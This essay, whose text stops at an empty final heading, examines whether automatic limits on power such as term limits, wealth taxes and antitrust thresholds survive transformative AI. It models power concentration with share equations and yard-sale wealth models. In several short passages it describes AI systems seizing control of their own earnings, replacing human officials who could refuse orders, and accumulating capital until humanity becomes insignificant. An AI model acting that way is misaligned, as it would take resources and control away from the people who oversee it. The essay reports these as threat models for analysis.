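# Automatic limits on power and whether they survive transformative AI

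## What an automatic limit on power is

An automatic limit on power is a rule that reduces or ends an actor's power once a stated condition holds, without a new political decision. US presidential term limits are a familiar example. The Twentieth Amendment to the Constitution ends every presidential term at noon on 20 January. The Twenty-Second, which the states ratified in 1951 after Franklin D. Roosevelt had won a third and a fourth term, bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Together, they end a president's powers after a second term without any further decision.

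South Korea removed a president in the opposite way. Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament. The National Assembly impeached him, and the Constitutional Court then had to judge the case. The judges found that Yoon had broken the constitution and the law, that the violations were grave, and that the public interest in removing him far outweighed the harm of dismissing a sitting president (Won 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). All eight voted for removal on 4 April 2025, after 11 hearings and 16 witnesses. The case took 111 days, the longest the court had spent on an impeachment, according to the news service Korea Pro. The procedure worked, but while rival crowds filled the main roads of Seoul, every stage depended on people who could have chosen otherwise.

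### The five parts of a limit

Five things determine what an automatic limit does in practice. One is its *base*, or what it measures, which could be years in office, income, wealth, market share, or *compute* (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems).

The *trigger* is the condition or date at which the limit starts to apply, and small differences in its wording matter. The Twenty-Second Amendment bars a two-term president only from being elected president again. The US Government Publishing Office's official commentary, *Twenty-Second Amendment* (2022), notes that such a person could still succeed to the presidency from the vice-presidency, although the Twelfth Amendment may bar him or her from becoming vice president. Congress considered a broader draft that would have made two-term presidents ineligible to hold the office at all, but chose the narrower one.

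*Resistance* is how much the limit slows an actor's growth, in percentage points a year. For example, an annual tax of 2% on the value of a fortune growing by 8% a year reduces its growth to about 6%, so the resistance is about two points. That is a lot for a fortune growing at 4% but hardly noticeable for one growing at 50%. A term limit, by contrast, has no effect until the term ends, and then it ends the officeholder's hold on the office completely.

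The *enforcer* is whoever must act for the limit to take effect, such as a tax office, a competition authority, a court, or the officials responsible for keeping a barred candidate off the ballot.

Finally, it matters who can amend the rule, because a limit does not bind an actor who can rewrite it. Three-fourths of the American states would have to ratify a repeal of the Twenty-Second Amendment. South Korea, which allows its presidents a single five-year term, has an extra safeguard. Under Article 128(2) of its constitution, an amendment that lengthens the term or permits re-election does not apply to the president in office when the country adopts it (The Korea Times, 2026).

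That safeguard came into dispute in 2026. Lee Jae Myung, who won the election after Yoon's removal, had campaigned for a four-year term with one possible re-election. In July the speaker of the National Assembly, Cho Jeong-sik, a Lee loyalist, said that whether an incumbent can seek another term "is ultimately a matter for the people to decide", which seemed to imply that a popular vote might override Article 128. Lee has distanced himself from the idea, telling Korean residents in Paris, "My term is clearly limited under the Constitution" (Seong, 2026). ConstitutionNet's *South Korea's president supports constitutional amendment shortening presidential term* (2026) reports that he is even open to a shorter term if the reform requires one.

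### What sets a limit off

Societies use many such rules. The five kinds considered here fall into three groups, according to whether time, size or succession sets them off.

The passage of time triggers term limits and sunset clauses. A term limit caps the number of years or terms that one person may hold an office, regardless of how well they have governed or how many voters want them to stay. A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This shifts the work onto those who want to keep the power, who must assemble a majority a second time.

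Antitrust thresholds and progressive taxes take effect based on size. An antitrust threshold is a level, often a market share or the value of a merger, above which competition law treats a company more strictly. A company that crosses it may have to report a merger before completing it, or the authority may presume that the merger harms competition. A progressive tax takes a larger share of a large income or fortune than of a small one. The schedule of rates is already set, so nobody has to single out the rich each year.

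Inheritance rules depend on succession, the passing of property from the dead to the living. An estate tax takes part of a fortune at that point, and the law in some countries also requires the owner to divide it among several heirs.

### Degrees of automaticity

No limit on power is fully automatic. Even when a term expires at noon, soldiers and officials have to stop taking orders from the person whose term has ended. The table ranks the kinds of limit by how much further action they need, from least to most.

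| Limit | What happens if nobody acts | What people must do to make it effective |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause, or the end of a fixed term | The power lapses | Stop obeying the former holder |
| Bar on re-election | A popular former president can run again | Election officials or courts must refuse the candidacy |
| Progressive tax | Income that no employer or bank reports goes untaxed | Taxpayers must declare it; the tax office must check and collect |
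| Inheritance rule | The heirs keep the whole estate | Someone must value the estate; the tax office must assess it and collect |
| Antitrust threshold | The company keeps its position | An authority must investigate, assess the market, sue and win |

The order is approximate. A progressive tax is almost as automatic as an expiry date when employers withhold it from wages, but a tax on shares in a private company needs a valuation, which the owner can dispute for years. Impeachment belongs below the last row because it has no fixed threshold and every step requires a new decision.

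How much enforcement a rule needs depends largely on its base, meaning the quantity it measures. Years in office are easy to count, but market share depends on how the market is defined, and a company with good lawyers will argue for a broad definition that makes its share look smaller. The rules that need the least enforcement therefore tend to measure something simple, which may be a poor proxy for power.

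A record of compliance can also make a limit look stronger than it is. GPO observes that the Twenty-Second Amendment "has yet to be applied", so the only evidence that it works is that presidents have complied. That is weak evidence of what would happen if a very strong president refused.

### Transformative AI and three scenarios

*Transformative AI* means AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work without human help. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, under which machines perform every such task unaided and better than people do. The paper examines each economic policy it surveys under three scenarios, which are also useful for judging limits on power.

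In the first, AI remains a tool. People use it to work faster, but every essential task still needs a person, so the supply of skilled human work limits the whole economy. At a competition authority, for example, software finds the incriminating email in an afternoon, but lawyers still build the case.

In the second scenario, partial automation, AI performs some essential tasks on its own, and people move to the tasks it cannot do, where their work is scarce and well paid. At the authority, AI might analyse the market and draft the complaint while people question witnesses and decide whether to sue. Output rises much more than in the first scenario, though the remaining human tasks eventually limit how far it can rise.

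Under full automation, AI can do all the essential tasks, so human work becomes dispensable. The authority no longer needs its lawyers, and the company it is investigating no longer needs its employees. Physical capital, such as computer chips and robots, now limits growth.

Using a formal model of production, Growiec and colleagues expect inequality to rise temporarily in the first two scenarios, for longer under partial automation, and then fall back towards its level before AI. Under full automation, inequality stays high in their model unless policy reduces it. The *labour share*, the part of national income that pays for human work, shrinks towards zero, and people's incomes come to depend on how much capital they own. These results are long-run tendencies under simplified assumptions, with no dates attached.

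As of December 2026, AI is not transformative in this sense. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks AI can reliably perform doubles every seven months, and the computing power devoted to leading models every six. They also find the economic effects disappointing so far outside narrow uses such as coding, probably because firms take time to reorganise around a new technology. Most of the economy is therefore still in the first scenario, while parts of software development have entered the second.

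### Who might become dominant

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. The actor that gains most power through AI could be a company, its owners or a government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme in which almost all global power ends up with a single country, company or person.

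It could also be an AI system. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds AI as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and enterprises, one that both checks the other three and is checked by them. Growiec and colleagues consider AI that controls its own earnings, either because managers chasing market share gave it that authority or because the AI seized it. They note that the effect on inequality among a country's inhabitants is the same as if foreigners had received the money.

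Who the actor is matters because legislators write limits with a particular kind of actor in mind. An AI system, for example, has no term of office to complete and leaves no estate to tax.

### Why existing checks may not carry over

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research group Forethought, described the general worry in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to tackle pressing problems. Hadshar said that present-day checks and balances "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds and human capability levels". It is unclear whether they will still hold if vast amounts of AI labour are added to the system.

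One of the argument's two main strands concerns cooperation. Anyone who wants to run a giant company or stage a coup currently needs many people to go along with it, and those people can refuse. According to Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile *Extreme power concentration*, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. If AI can do the work, a small group won't have to persuade anybody, and ordinary people will no longer be able to resist by withholding their labour.

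The other strand is that an actor with millions of AI workers could change the situation faster than courts and legislatures can respond. The profile suggests that elections might come too rarely to have much influence. Rapid change would also make it harder for people to see what was going on, particularly if the powerful were trying to hide it.

Qureshi's main objection was that hardly anyone wants this outcome, and even most of today's powerful people don't, so we would expect people to join forces against it. Hadshar replied that they might notice too late, be busy with more visible problems such as war and unemployment, or take the money on offer. She conceded that human institutions would probably respond in time if change continued at its usual pace, but she did not find that pace plausible. The profile allows that power might stay dispersed for other reasons, since AI that improves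 AI may yield smaller gains than many expect, and ordinary regulation may be enough.

These arguments are a reason to be suspicious of checks in general, but they don't establish that any particular limit will fail, and the two apply to different limits. Speed is mainly a problem for rules near the bottom of the ranking, where an enforcer has to gather evidence and win a case. A company whose capabilities were doubling every few months could have become a substantially different opponent in the 111 days that the Korean court needed to decide Yoon's case. A term that ends at noon on a fixed day has no such delay, but it does depend on cooperation. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn against them, and that loyal AI systems could take over those roles. A president who stayed on past noon with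 such systems in place would need far fewer people to keep obeying.

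## How to test whether a limit holds against faster growth

Whether a court that takes 111 days is quick enough to limit an actor depends on the actor's *growth advantage*, which is how much faster it grows than everyone else, in percentage points a year, before any limit applies. If you can estimate this advantage and know the actor's present share, you can calculate with simple arithmetic how soon a limit must take effect and how strong it must be.

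### The share equation

Suppose a company holds a share s of some total, such as a country's wealth or the world's compute. Its holdings grow faster than everyone else's combined, and g is the difference between the two rates. Its share then changes according to

ds/dt = g · s(1 − s)

The left side is the speed at which the share rises. The factor s is there because a large actor adds more than a small one for the same percentage growth. The factor (1 − s) is there because an actor that already owns nearly everything has little share left to gain. The share therefore rises slowly at first, fastest at one half, and slowly again as it nears one.

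The calculation is easier with the odds, s/(1 − s), which are the actor's holdings divided by everyone else's. A share of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If the actor has a growth advantage of g a year, its odds are multiplied by e^(gt) after t years. Going from a 1% share to 50% requires a 99-fold increase in the odds, which takes 4.6/g years (4.6 is the natural logarithm of 99). That is about 153 years with a growth advantage of 3% a year, and about nine years with an advantage of 50% a year. Going from a 50% share to 99% takes the same amount of time again.

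These figures assume continuous compounding, so a g of 50% multiplies the odds by about 1.65 each year. With annual compounding, the nine years would become eleven.

Fast growth upsets a balance of power only if some actors grow faster than others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of the US economy, which is about eight times the size of Britain's and would stay so if both grew at the same exponential rate, however high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that explosive growth from AI could increase the differences between growth rates.

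### What delay costs

A company might have 10% of the total when a five-year competition case begins. At g = 5%, it has about 12.5% when the judgment arrives, and a remedy that suited it at the start probably still does. At g = 50%, it has about 57.5%, more than all its rivals together. In the 111 days the Korean court took, the company's share would have grown to only about 11.5%, even at the higher rate.

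Because the odds depend on the growth rate g multiplied by the delay t, a five-year delay at 5% annual growth does as much damage as a six-month delay at 50%. If g rose tenfold, an authority would need to work ten times as fast to keep the same odds. The delay runs from the moment the actor crosses the trigger until the remedy has an effect, so it includes the trial as well as the time officials take to notice, investigate, hear appeals and check compliance.

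The authority could instead start earlier. If a case takes five years and the authority wants to keep the company below 20%, it can wait until the company has about 16% when g is 5%, but must begin at 2% when g is 50%. A trigger that low would catch many companies that would never become dominant, and the authority would have little evidence to distinguish them from those that would.

### Constant and rising resistance

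A limit that acts quickly still fails if it is too weak. The simplest kind of limit subtracts a constant r percentage points from an actor's growth rate, whatever the actor's size. If the actor would otherwise grow g points faster than everyone else, its remaining advantage is g − r. Its share shrinks if r is larger than g, but if r is smaller, the actor still ends up with nearly everything, only later.

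The length of the delay depends heavily on g. When g is 3%, the rise from 1% to 50% takes 153 years without resistance and 460 years with a resistance of two percentage points, roughly what an annual 2% wealth tax provides. When g is 50%, the same resistance adds less than five months.

Resistance can instead rise with the actor's share, s. In the simplest version it equals k·s, so with k = 0.5, each percentage point of share adds half a point of resistance. The share stops growing when k·s equals the actor's growth advantage, g, which happens at a share of g/k. The share rises when it is below that level and falls when it is above, so if a lucky year pushes it above g/k, it moves back down.

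At g = 5%, a schedule with k = 0.5 holds the actor's share at 10%. At g = 50%, the same schedule has its stopping point at 100%, so it doesn't stop the actor. It also barely slows the actor's rise from 1% to 50%, which takes about 11 years instead of the nine it would take without the limit. Holding the share at 20% when g = 50% requires k = 2.5, which means cutting the annual growth rate of an actor with a fifth of the total by 50 percentage points.

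| | g = 3% | g = 5% | g = 20% | g = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years from 1% to 50% with no limit | 153 | 92 | 23 | 9.2 |
| Years from 1% to 50% with constant resistance of 2 points | 460 | 153 | 26 | 9.6 |
| Share after a five-year delay, starting from 10% | 11.4% | 12.5% | 23% | 57.5% |
| Share at which resistance of 0.5·s stops the actor | 6% | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| k needed to hold the actor at 20% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |

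Rising resistance is better than constant resistance because it gives a stable ceiling, but that ceiling rises in proportion to g. When legislators choose k to suit the growth rates they know, they also set the growth rate at which their limit stops working, usually without noticing.

### How fair trades concentrate wealth

The share equation takes g as given. Physicists and mathematicians have also studied how wealth concentrates when nobody has an advantage to begin with, by simulating large numbers of people who trade at random. Anirban Chakraborti proposed the best-known version, the *yard-sale model*, in 2002. It works like this:

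1. Start with a population, say 1,000 people, who all have the same wealth.
2. Pick two of them at random. The amount at stake is a fixed fraction of the poorer person's wealth, since few people risk everything they own in one deal.
3. Flip a fair coin. The winner takes the stake from the loser.
4. Repeat this millions of times with new pairs.

One person ends up with practically everything, even though every flip is fair. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2015 proof that this always happens in the basic model, whatever the starting point.

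This happens because a gain and a loss of the same percentage don't cancel out. Suppose a trader with $100 makes two trades with a much richer partner, staking 20% of their current money each time, and wins one and loses the other. The trader's money goes from $100 to $120 to $96 if the win comes first, and from $100 to $80 to $96 if the loss does. Either way, the richer trader gains the $4 that the poorer one lost. The richer trader also stakes only a tiny fraction of their wealth, so they can survive a longer run of losses.

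Wealth can still concentrate when the odds favour the poor. In Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, Bruce Boghosian, a mathematician at Tufts University, describes a game in which a player gains 20% on heads and loses 17% on tails. A player who starts with $100 can expect to gain $1.50 on the first flip, but will have $98.02 after five heads and five tails. When Boghosian applies the same percentages to a population of 1,000 traders, always giving the better terms to the poorer trader in each exchange, a single oligarch still emerges.

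The result depends on the rule for the stake. If the loser pays a fraction of their own wealth, the distribution stabilizes, because the rich have far more to lose in each trade. But *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) observes that nobody seeking a profit would accept such terms from a poorer partner.

### The critical point

Real economies have not collapsed into the hands of one person, so Boghosian and colleagues added two opposing forces to the model.

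Under *flat redistribution*, everyone gives up the same fraction of their wealth per unit of time, written τ (tau), and receives an equal share of the proceeds. People with above-average wealth lose on balance and people with below-average wealth gain, so everyone's wealth gradually moves towards the mean.

The other is *wealth-attained advantage*, written ζ (zeta), which biases the coin towards the richer trader in proportion to the wealth gap between the two. It represents the advantages of being rich, such as lower interest on loans and better financial advice.

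While the advantage ζ is below the redistribution rate τ, inequality persists but no single person holds a noticeable part of the total wealth. Once ζ exceeds τ, an oligarch appears with a share of 1 − τ/ζ, while the rest of the population still has an ordinary spread of wealth. If ζ is twice τ, the oligarch holds half the total. Boghosian and colleagues compare crossing the critical point, where ζ equals τ, to a phase transition, like the freezing of water.

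The oligarch's share rises smoothly from zero beyond that point. In an earlier version by Cristian Moukarzel and others, the coin favoured the richer trader by a fixed amount, however small the wealth gap, and the economy jumped straight to total oligarchy. Both versions have a threshold, but an observer would get some warning only in the smooth one.

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, then worked out how the oligarch's share, c, changes over time:

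dc/dt = c[−τ + ζ(1 − c)]

Here τ is the rate that the very richest pay. When τ is zero, this is the share equation with ζ in place of g. When ζ is below τ, the bracket is negative at every value of c, so even an established oligarch's share shrinks towards zero. When ζ is above τ, even the slightest lead grows, initially at a rate of ζ − τ, and the share levels off at 1 − τ/ζ.

The levy τ is constant, yet it stops the oligarch short of 100% without contradicting the earlier result, because the money goes to everyone else. Constant resistance, as defined above, slows the actor without changing anyone else's growth, whereas the levy in the yard-sale model also speeds up everyone else's growth. A 2% levy on an actor with half the total adds 2% a year to what everyone else has, and the same levy on an actor with 90% adds 18%. Counting both effects, the resistance is τ/(1 − s), which rises with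 the actor's share s.

But it rises too late to be of much use against fast growth. With a levy of 2% a year, the actor's share levels off at 33% if its growth advantage is 3%, but at 96% if the advantage is 50%. Keeping the share to 20% with a 50% advantage would take a levy of 40% a year. The recipients also have to keep the money as capital, because if they spend it on the dominant company's products, some of it goes back to the company.

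Tax schedules are rarely flat, so *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (Polk and Boghosian, 2020) lets the redistribution rate vary with wealth. Whether an oligarch appears then depends on the rate the schedule approaches at the top. A tax that is steep for most rich people but that the largest fortunes can avoid would therefore fail to prevent an oligarch, whatever its average rate. Boghosian and colleagues suggest this is also why real oligarchs care a great deal about taxes on capital gains and inheritance but little about individual deals.

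### Fitting the model to real economies

In *The Affine Wealth Model*, Li, Boghosian and Li (2016) extended the model to allow for people in debt. They fitted it to ten US household surveys from 1989 to 2016, after adding the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, whom the surveys leave out. The fitted curves differ from the data by less than 0.16% on average. In all ten surveys, the advantage exceeded redistribution. In the best fit for 2016, the advantage was 0.050, redistribution was 0.036, and about 30% of national wealth was in the oligarchic part.

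Polk and Boghosian did the same for 14 European countries, using surveys from 2008 to 2010, and found all of them close to the critical point. All but the Netherlands were slightly on the oligarchic side.

These numbers are rates per transaction rather than per year, so it would be a mistake to read them as tax rates. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a precise link to ordinary economic indicators is still missing. The fitted redistribution rate for Greece is twelve times Germany's, which is hard to reconcile with the two countries' actual tax systems. The ratio of the two parameters is more believable because it is steadier than either alone. Even using the ratio means assuming that the distribution has had time to settle, which is doubtful if AI is changing the economy quickly. A close fit is also limited evidence for the mechanism, because other processes could produce a similar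 curve.

### What the models leave out

The yard-sale model has no production, which Greenberg and Gao (2023), in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, regard as a central weakness of the whole literature. Most of the models they review move a fixed stock of something like money between identical people, with no firms, wages or classes. Some researchers also compare the resulting distribution of wealth with data on income, which is not the same as wealth. Boghosian and colleagues themselves want production and consumption added to the model before anyone uses it for policy. The Pudding (2022), which publishes visual essays, quotes the economist Gabriel Zucman calling the model "relevant as a simple statistical model of wealth distributions", but adds that it can't really inform specific policy decisions.

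Some researchers have filled parts of this gap and still found the threshold. In *Simulation of a generalized asset exchange model with economic growth*, Liu, Lubbers and colleagues (2021) let total wealth grow and divided the new wealth according to a parameter λ. At λ = 0 everyone gets an equal share, and at λ = 1 each person's share is proportional to their existing wealth. When λ is below 1, everyone's wealth grows and people move up and down the ranking. At 1 or above, wealth condenses as in the original model, and mobility disappears. Growth can therefore prevent an oligarchy if enough of it goes to people who have little, but growth in proportion to existing wealth does not offset the effect of the trades.

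*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a model without random trades, in which wealth concentrates because some households earn persistently higher returns than others. Taxes on wealth cut the Gini coefficient of wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything. An income tax that funds a universal basic income barely changes it. Wossnig presents these results as conditional on the model's assumptions, but they agree with a proof, reported by Greenberg and Gao, that income taxes alone don't prevent condensation in models like the yard sale.

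The share equation suggests one reason. If the state spends the revenue rather than handing out capital, a flat income tax of 40% reduces everyone's growth by the same proportion, so an actor's growth advantage, g, falls from 50% to 30%. The actor then needs 15 years instead of nine to go from a 1% share to 50%. This tax can only shrink the advantage, whereas a levy on holdings can reverse it.

Leaving out politics is a more serious omission. These models keep the redistribution rate fixed, but a real oligarch can lobby to lower it. With an advantage of 5% and a levy of 4%, the oligarch's share of the country's wealth levels off at 20%. If that share buys enough influence to halve the levy, it levels off at 60% instead, giving the oligarch three times the resources for further lobbying.

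The growth advantage is also unlikely to stay constant. Forethought describes how it could increase if larger economies grow faster, or fade if followers copy the leader's technology or the leader trades with them. An actor that starts with 10% and g = 50% gets no further than 32% if its advantage halves every two years, even without any limit. If the advantage takes five years to halve, the actor reaches 80%. A forecast that extends today's g for decades will usually be wrong, so the figures in the table are best read as what happens if nothing else intervenes.

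The threshold is still a useful check because it doesn't require such a forecast. We can compare two rates at one moment to see whether the actor's share is about to rise or fall. The result is similar whether the advantage comes from luck in trading, better returns or a lead in AI. A limit that fails this check needs support from something else, such as diffusion or political opposition, and anyone who relies on that support should be able to identify it.

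### The test

The following procedure works for any automatic limit, provided that its base is something one can express as a share of a total.

1. **Choose the ceiling.** Decide what the limit should measure, what total to compare it with, and the largest share that any one actor may safely hold.
2. **Estimate the growth advantage.** Use the growth of that same quantity, before the limit applies, and take a range rather than a single figure. For a company, this could run from its recent record to the 50% case.
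3. **Check the delay.** Add up the time from the trigger to the first real effect, and multiply the actor's odds at the trigger by e^(gt). If the resulting share is above the ceiling, the limit comes too late, however strong it is. For a term limit or a sunset clause, t is the time left before the date. These have no resistance until then, so the next step doesn't apply to them.
4. **Check the resistance at the ceiling.** Compare it with g, using what the actor would really pay or lose rather than the rate in the statute. If the proceeds become other people's capital, divide the levy by one minus the ceiling. A limit whose resistance is below g will let the actor through.
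5. **Find the breaking point.** Raise g until the limit fails one of the two checks.

For example, a rule might start to apply when a company has 5% of a country's compute, take two years to have any effect, and then add half a point of resistance for each point of share. The ceiling is a 20% share. During the two years, the company's share rises to 5.5% at g = 5% and to 12.5% at g = 50%, so the rule passes the delay check in both cases. At the ceiling, the rule provides ten points of resistance, which is enough at g = 5%, where the company levels off at 10%, but far too little at g = 50%. The breaking point is a growth advantage of 10% a year. Faster enforcement would not raise it, because the schedule would still provide only ten points of resistance at the ceiling.

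## Limits that no law created, and what full automation does to them

The rule in that example fails once a company's growth advantage passes 10% a year. Large actors have rarely kept up such an advantage for decades, and the law is only part of the reason. Scarce labour, the inefficiency of very large organisations and the spread of knowledge to rivals have also held them back, so legal limits have mostly had to offset small advantages. These natural limits work largely because production needs people, and full automation weakens all of them at once.

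### Scarce labour

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel explain why saving by the rich has not made incomes ever more unequal. In their example, hammers lose value and hands gain value when there are more hammers than hands to use them. Similarly, when a rich family invests more, each worker has more equipment, so an hour of work produces more and wages rise. Each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, so the return on capital falls. If it falls fast enough, capital owners as a group end up with a smaller share of national income than before the investment.

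Whether it falls fast enough depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms use 20% more equipment per worker in response, the elasticity is 2. More capital raises capital's share of income if the elasticity is above 1, when capital and labour are called *gross substitutes*, and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1, when they are called *gross complements*.

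The table shows what happens in a simple economy with a constant elasticity if the capital stock doubles and the number of workers stays the same. Capital starts with 40% of income.

| | Complements (elasticity 0.5) | Substitutes (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +25% | +36% |
| Total wages | +56% | +17% |
| Total income from capital | −22% | +65% |
| Capital's share of income | 25% | 49% |
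| Capital's share after ten doublings | under 0.1% | 96% |

When capital doubles, its owners earn less from it if capital and labor are complements. If the two are substitutes, workers still gain from each doubling but fall further behind the owners.

The owners in the first column lose as a group. A family that invests more than the others still raises its own income, mostly at the expense of other owners. Scarce labour therefore limits what owners as a class can take from the economy, but it does much less to stop one owner from outgrowing the rest.

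### The evidence on the past

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that capital had been a good substitute for labour for centuries, so wealth would keep concentrating unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupted it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a 2019 review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among the most technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital.

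Most inventions save labour, which also suggests that labour is the bottleneck. If an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could each do a worker's job, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. Growth at the frontier has been roughly steady for centuries, whereas an economy that could expand through capital alone should have sped up with each improvement in technology.

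Piketty's main evidence against the view that capital and labour are complements is that capital's share of income dipped in Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century, when both had relatively little capital. If the two were complements, the share should have risen. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the anomaly may disappear if one excludes housing and accounts properly for depreciation and prices.

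They have the stronger case in this dispute, but all the evidence comes from economies in which machines needed people, so it can show that the correction existed but not when it will end. To address that, Trammell and Patel argue from incentives. As long as wages keep rising, a machine that fully replaces a worker becomes more and more profitable to build, so somebody eventually will build one. From then on, robots stay useful even as they multiply, and the share of income going to their owners approaches 100%.

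### Who would receive the income

Capital is spread much less equally than the ability to work. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

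The actual figure would probably be higher, because rich and poor people hold different assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Company shares are more likely to gain, and Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for publicly traded shares is over 0.9. Nobody seems to have measured it directly, but the estimate follows from the fact that the richest 1% of households own 54% of these shares and the bottom half own 1%.

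If everyone then paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would stay at that high level. In practice the rich save a larger fraction and have access to better investments, so their lead would keep growing. At present, founders who start with little sometimes overtake people with old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody already owns.

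### Hardware, software and human work

"Capital" here covers both a robot and the program that runs it. Growiec and colleagues separate the two, which changes the forecast of who gets rich. In their model, output Y depends on physical capital K, including chips and robots, and on a cognitive input S, which directs it:

Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, AI)

H is human thinking and AI is the work of AI software. K and S are gross complements, since robots and instructions are useless without each other. The scenarios differ only in how H and AI combine. H and AI are complements while AI is a tool, and substitutes once AI can perform every essential task. Under partial automation, they are substitutes in some tasks and complements in others.

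| Long-run share of income | Physical capital | Human work | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Settles below 1 | The rest | Rises, then falls to 0 |
| Partial automation | Settles below 1 | The rest | Rises for longer, then falls to 0 |
| Full automation | Tends to 1 | Tends to 0 | May soar, then falls to 0 |

Income in this model goes to inputs that are both essential and scarce. In the first two scenarios, AI software multiplies much faster than human thinking, but some essential tasks still need a person, so workers keep a stable share of national income however good the software becomes. Physical capital can't receive all the income as long as production also needs human labor, which nobody can mass-produce.

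Full automation removes that input. Software can spread almost instantly to any suitable hardware, but chips and robots have to be built, so hardware becomes the bottleneck and its share tends to 1. AI software's share fades in every scenario because software is the easiest input to expand and so doesn't stay scarce.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between physical capital and cognitive input is 0.5, and cognitive input earns 60% of income. If AI replaced all the workers overnight, the owners of the software could at first collect almost all of that 60%. Their share would fall to 13% once the supply of cognitive work had grown tenfold relative to hardware, and to 1.5% after a hundredfold increase. An AI company without its own chips might therefore dominate for a few years and then lose most of its income to whoever owns the hardware.

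Physical capital's share of income approaches 1 only if software keeps outgrowing hardware. Growiec and colleagues also assume that physical capital and cognitive input grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case the two shares would stop changing before physical capital's share reached 1. Income is also not the same as power. A company that controls the software running everyone's robots could have great power over the robots' owners even if it earned little from the software.

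### Why labour might keep a share

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that the labour share would fall to zero, but accepts that capital's share could rise a long way, perhaps to 70% or 80%. It would reach 100% only if machines were perfect substitutes for people at every task, or if capital kept accumulating without end.

He thinks capital is unlikely to accumulate endlessly because the progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return for waiting, new capital must earn more than 33% a year to be worth building. If the return drops below that rate at any point as the capital stock grows, accumulation stops and labour keeps some of the income.

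This is a good reason not to treat a labour share of zero as the default. But Albrecht's hurdle applies to hardware, and in the model of Growiec and colleagues, the labour share can reach zero without an endless build-up of machines. Software can keep outgrowing human thinking even if the stock of hardware stays fixed, because software also improves through research.

Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers for as long as wages matter. If savers insist on 4% after tax, a 50% tax on capital income means that capital must earn 8% before tax. Firms then use less capital, and each worker produces less. A global tax would not prevent this, because savers who cannot move their money abroad can still spend it. The effect grows with capital's share of income. If the cost of capital rises by 10%, wages must fall for firms to break even, by about 7% when capital receives 40% of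 income and by about 23% when it receives 70%. The state can give the tax revenue to workers, so they need not be worse off overall. But the objection is serious during partial automation, when most people would still live on wages, and it weakens as wages disappear.

Some work might also stay human because customers want it to. Trammell and Patel concede that labour's share of income could rise if labour remained a bottleneck for some important goods and services. But they don't think a few such jobs would be enough to raise it unless customers moved their spending to the human version as the machine-made one became cheap. Patel has said he doesn't see why sports and restaurants would delay the construction of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that captures the energy of a star.

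Human waiters could keep the labour share well above zero without slowing a company that reinvests its profits in robot factories. People would restrain its growth only if they were indispensable somewhere in producing chips, robots or energy.

### Owners that are not human

All these forecasts assume that people will keep owning the capital. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows "very, very obviously" from Trammell and Patel's premises, but he considers several of the unstated ones absurd: that humans will remain the main owners, that they will stay in control of their decisions, and that governments will respect property claims forever, even claims to galaxies. He argues that if AI systems could own capital, the best investors among them would end up with all of it.

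Growiec and colleagues describe a milder version, in which AI systems respect human property but accumulate capital of their own. The human economy continues alongside a much faster one, and the human share of all capital shrinks towards zero. Inequality among people may even fall, so an official who watched only the Gini coefficient could see an improvement while humanity as a whole became insignificant.

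Mowshowitz's criticism doesn't restore the labour correction, because workers the economy no longer needs have no leverage over an owner, whether that owner is a person or an AI. But it means the total in the share equation should include whatever AI systems control, since a limit based only on comparisons between people would leave out the dominant actor.

### The labour share in 2026

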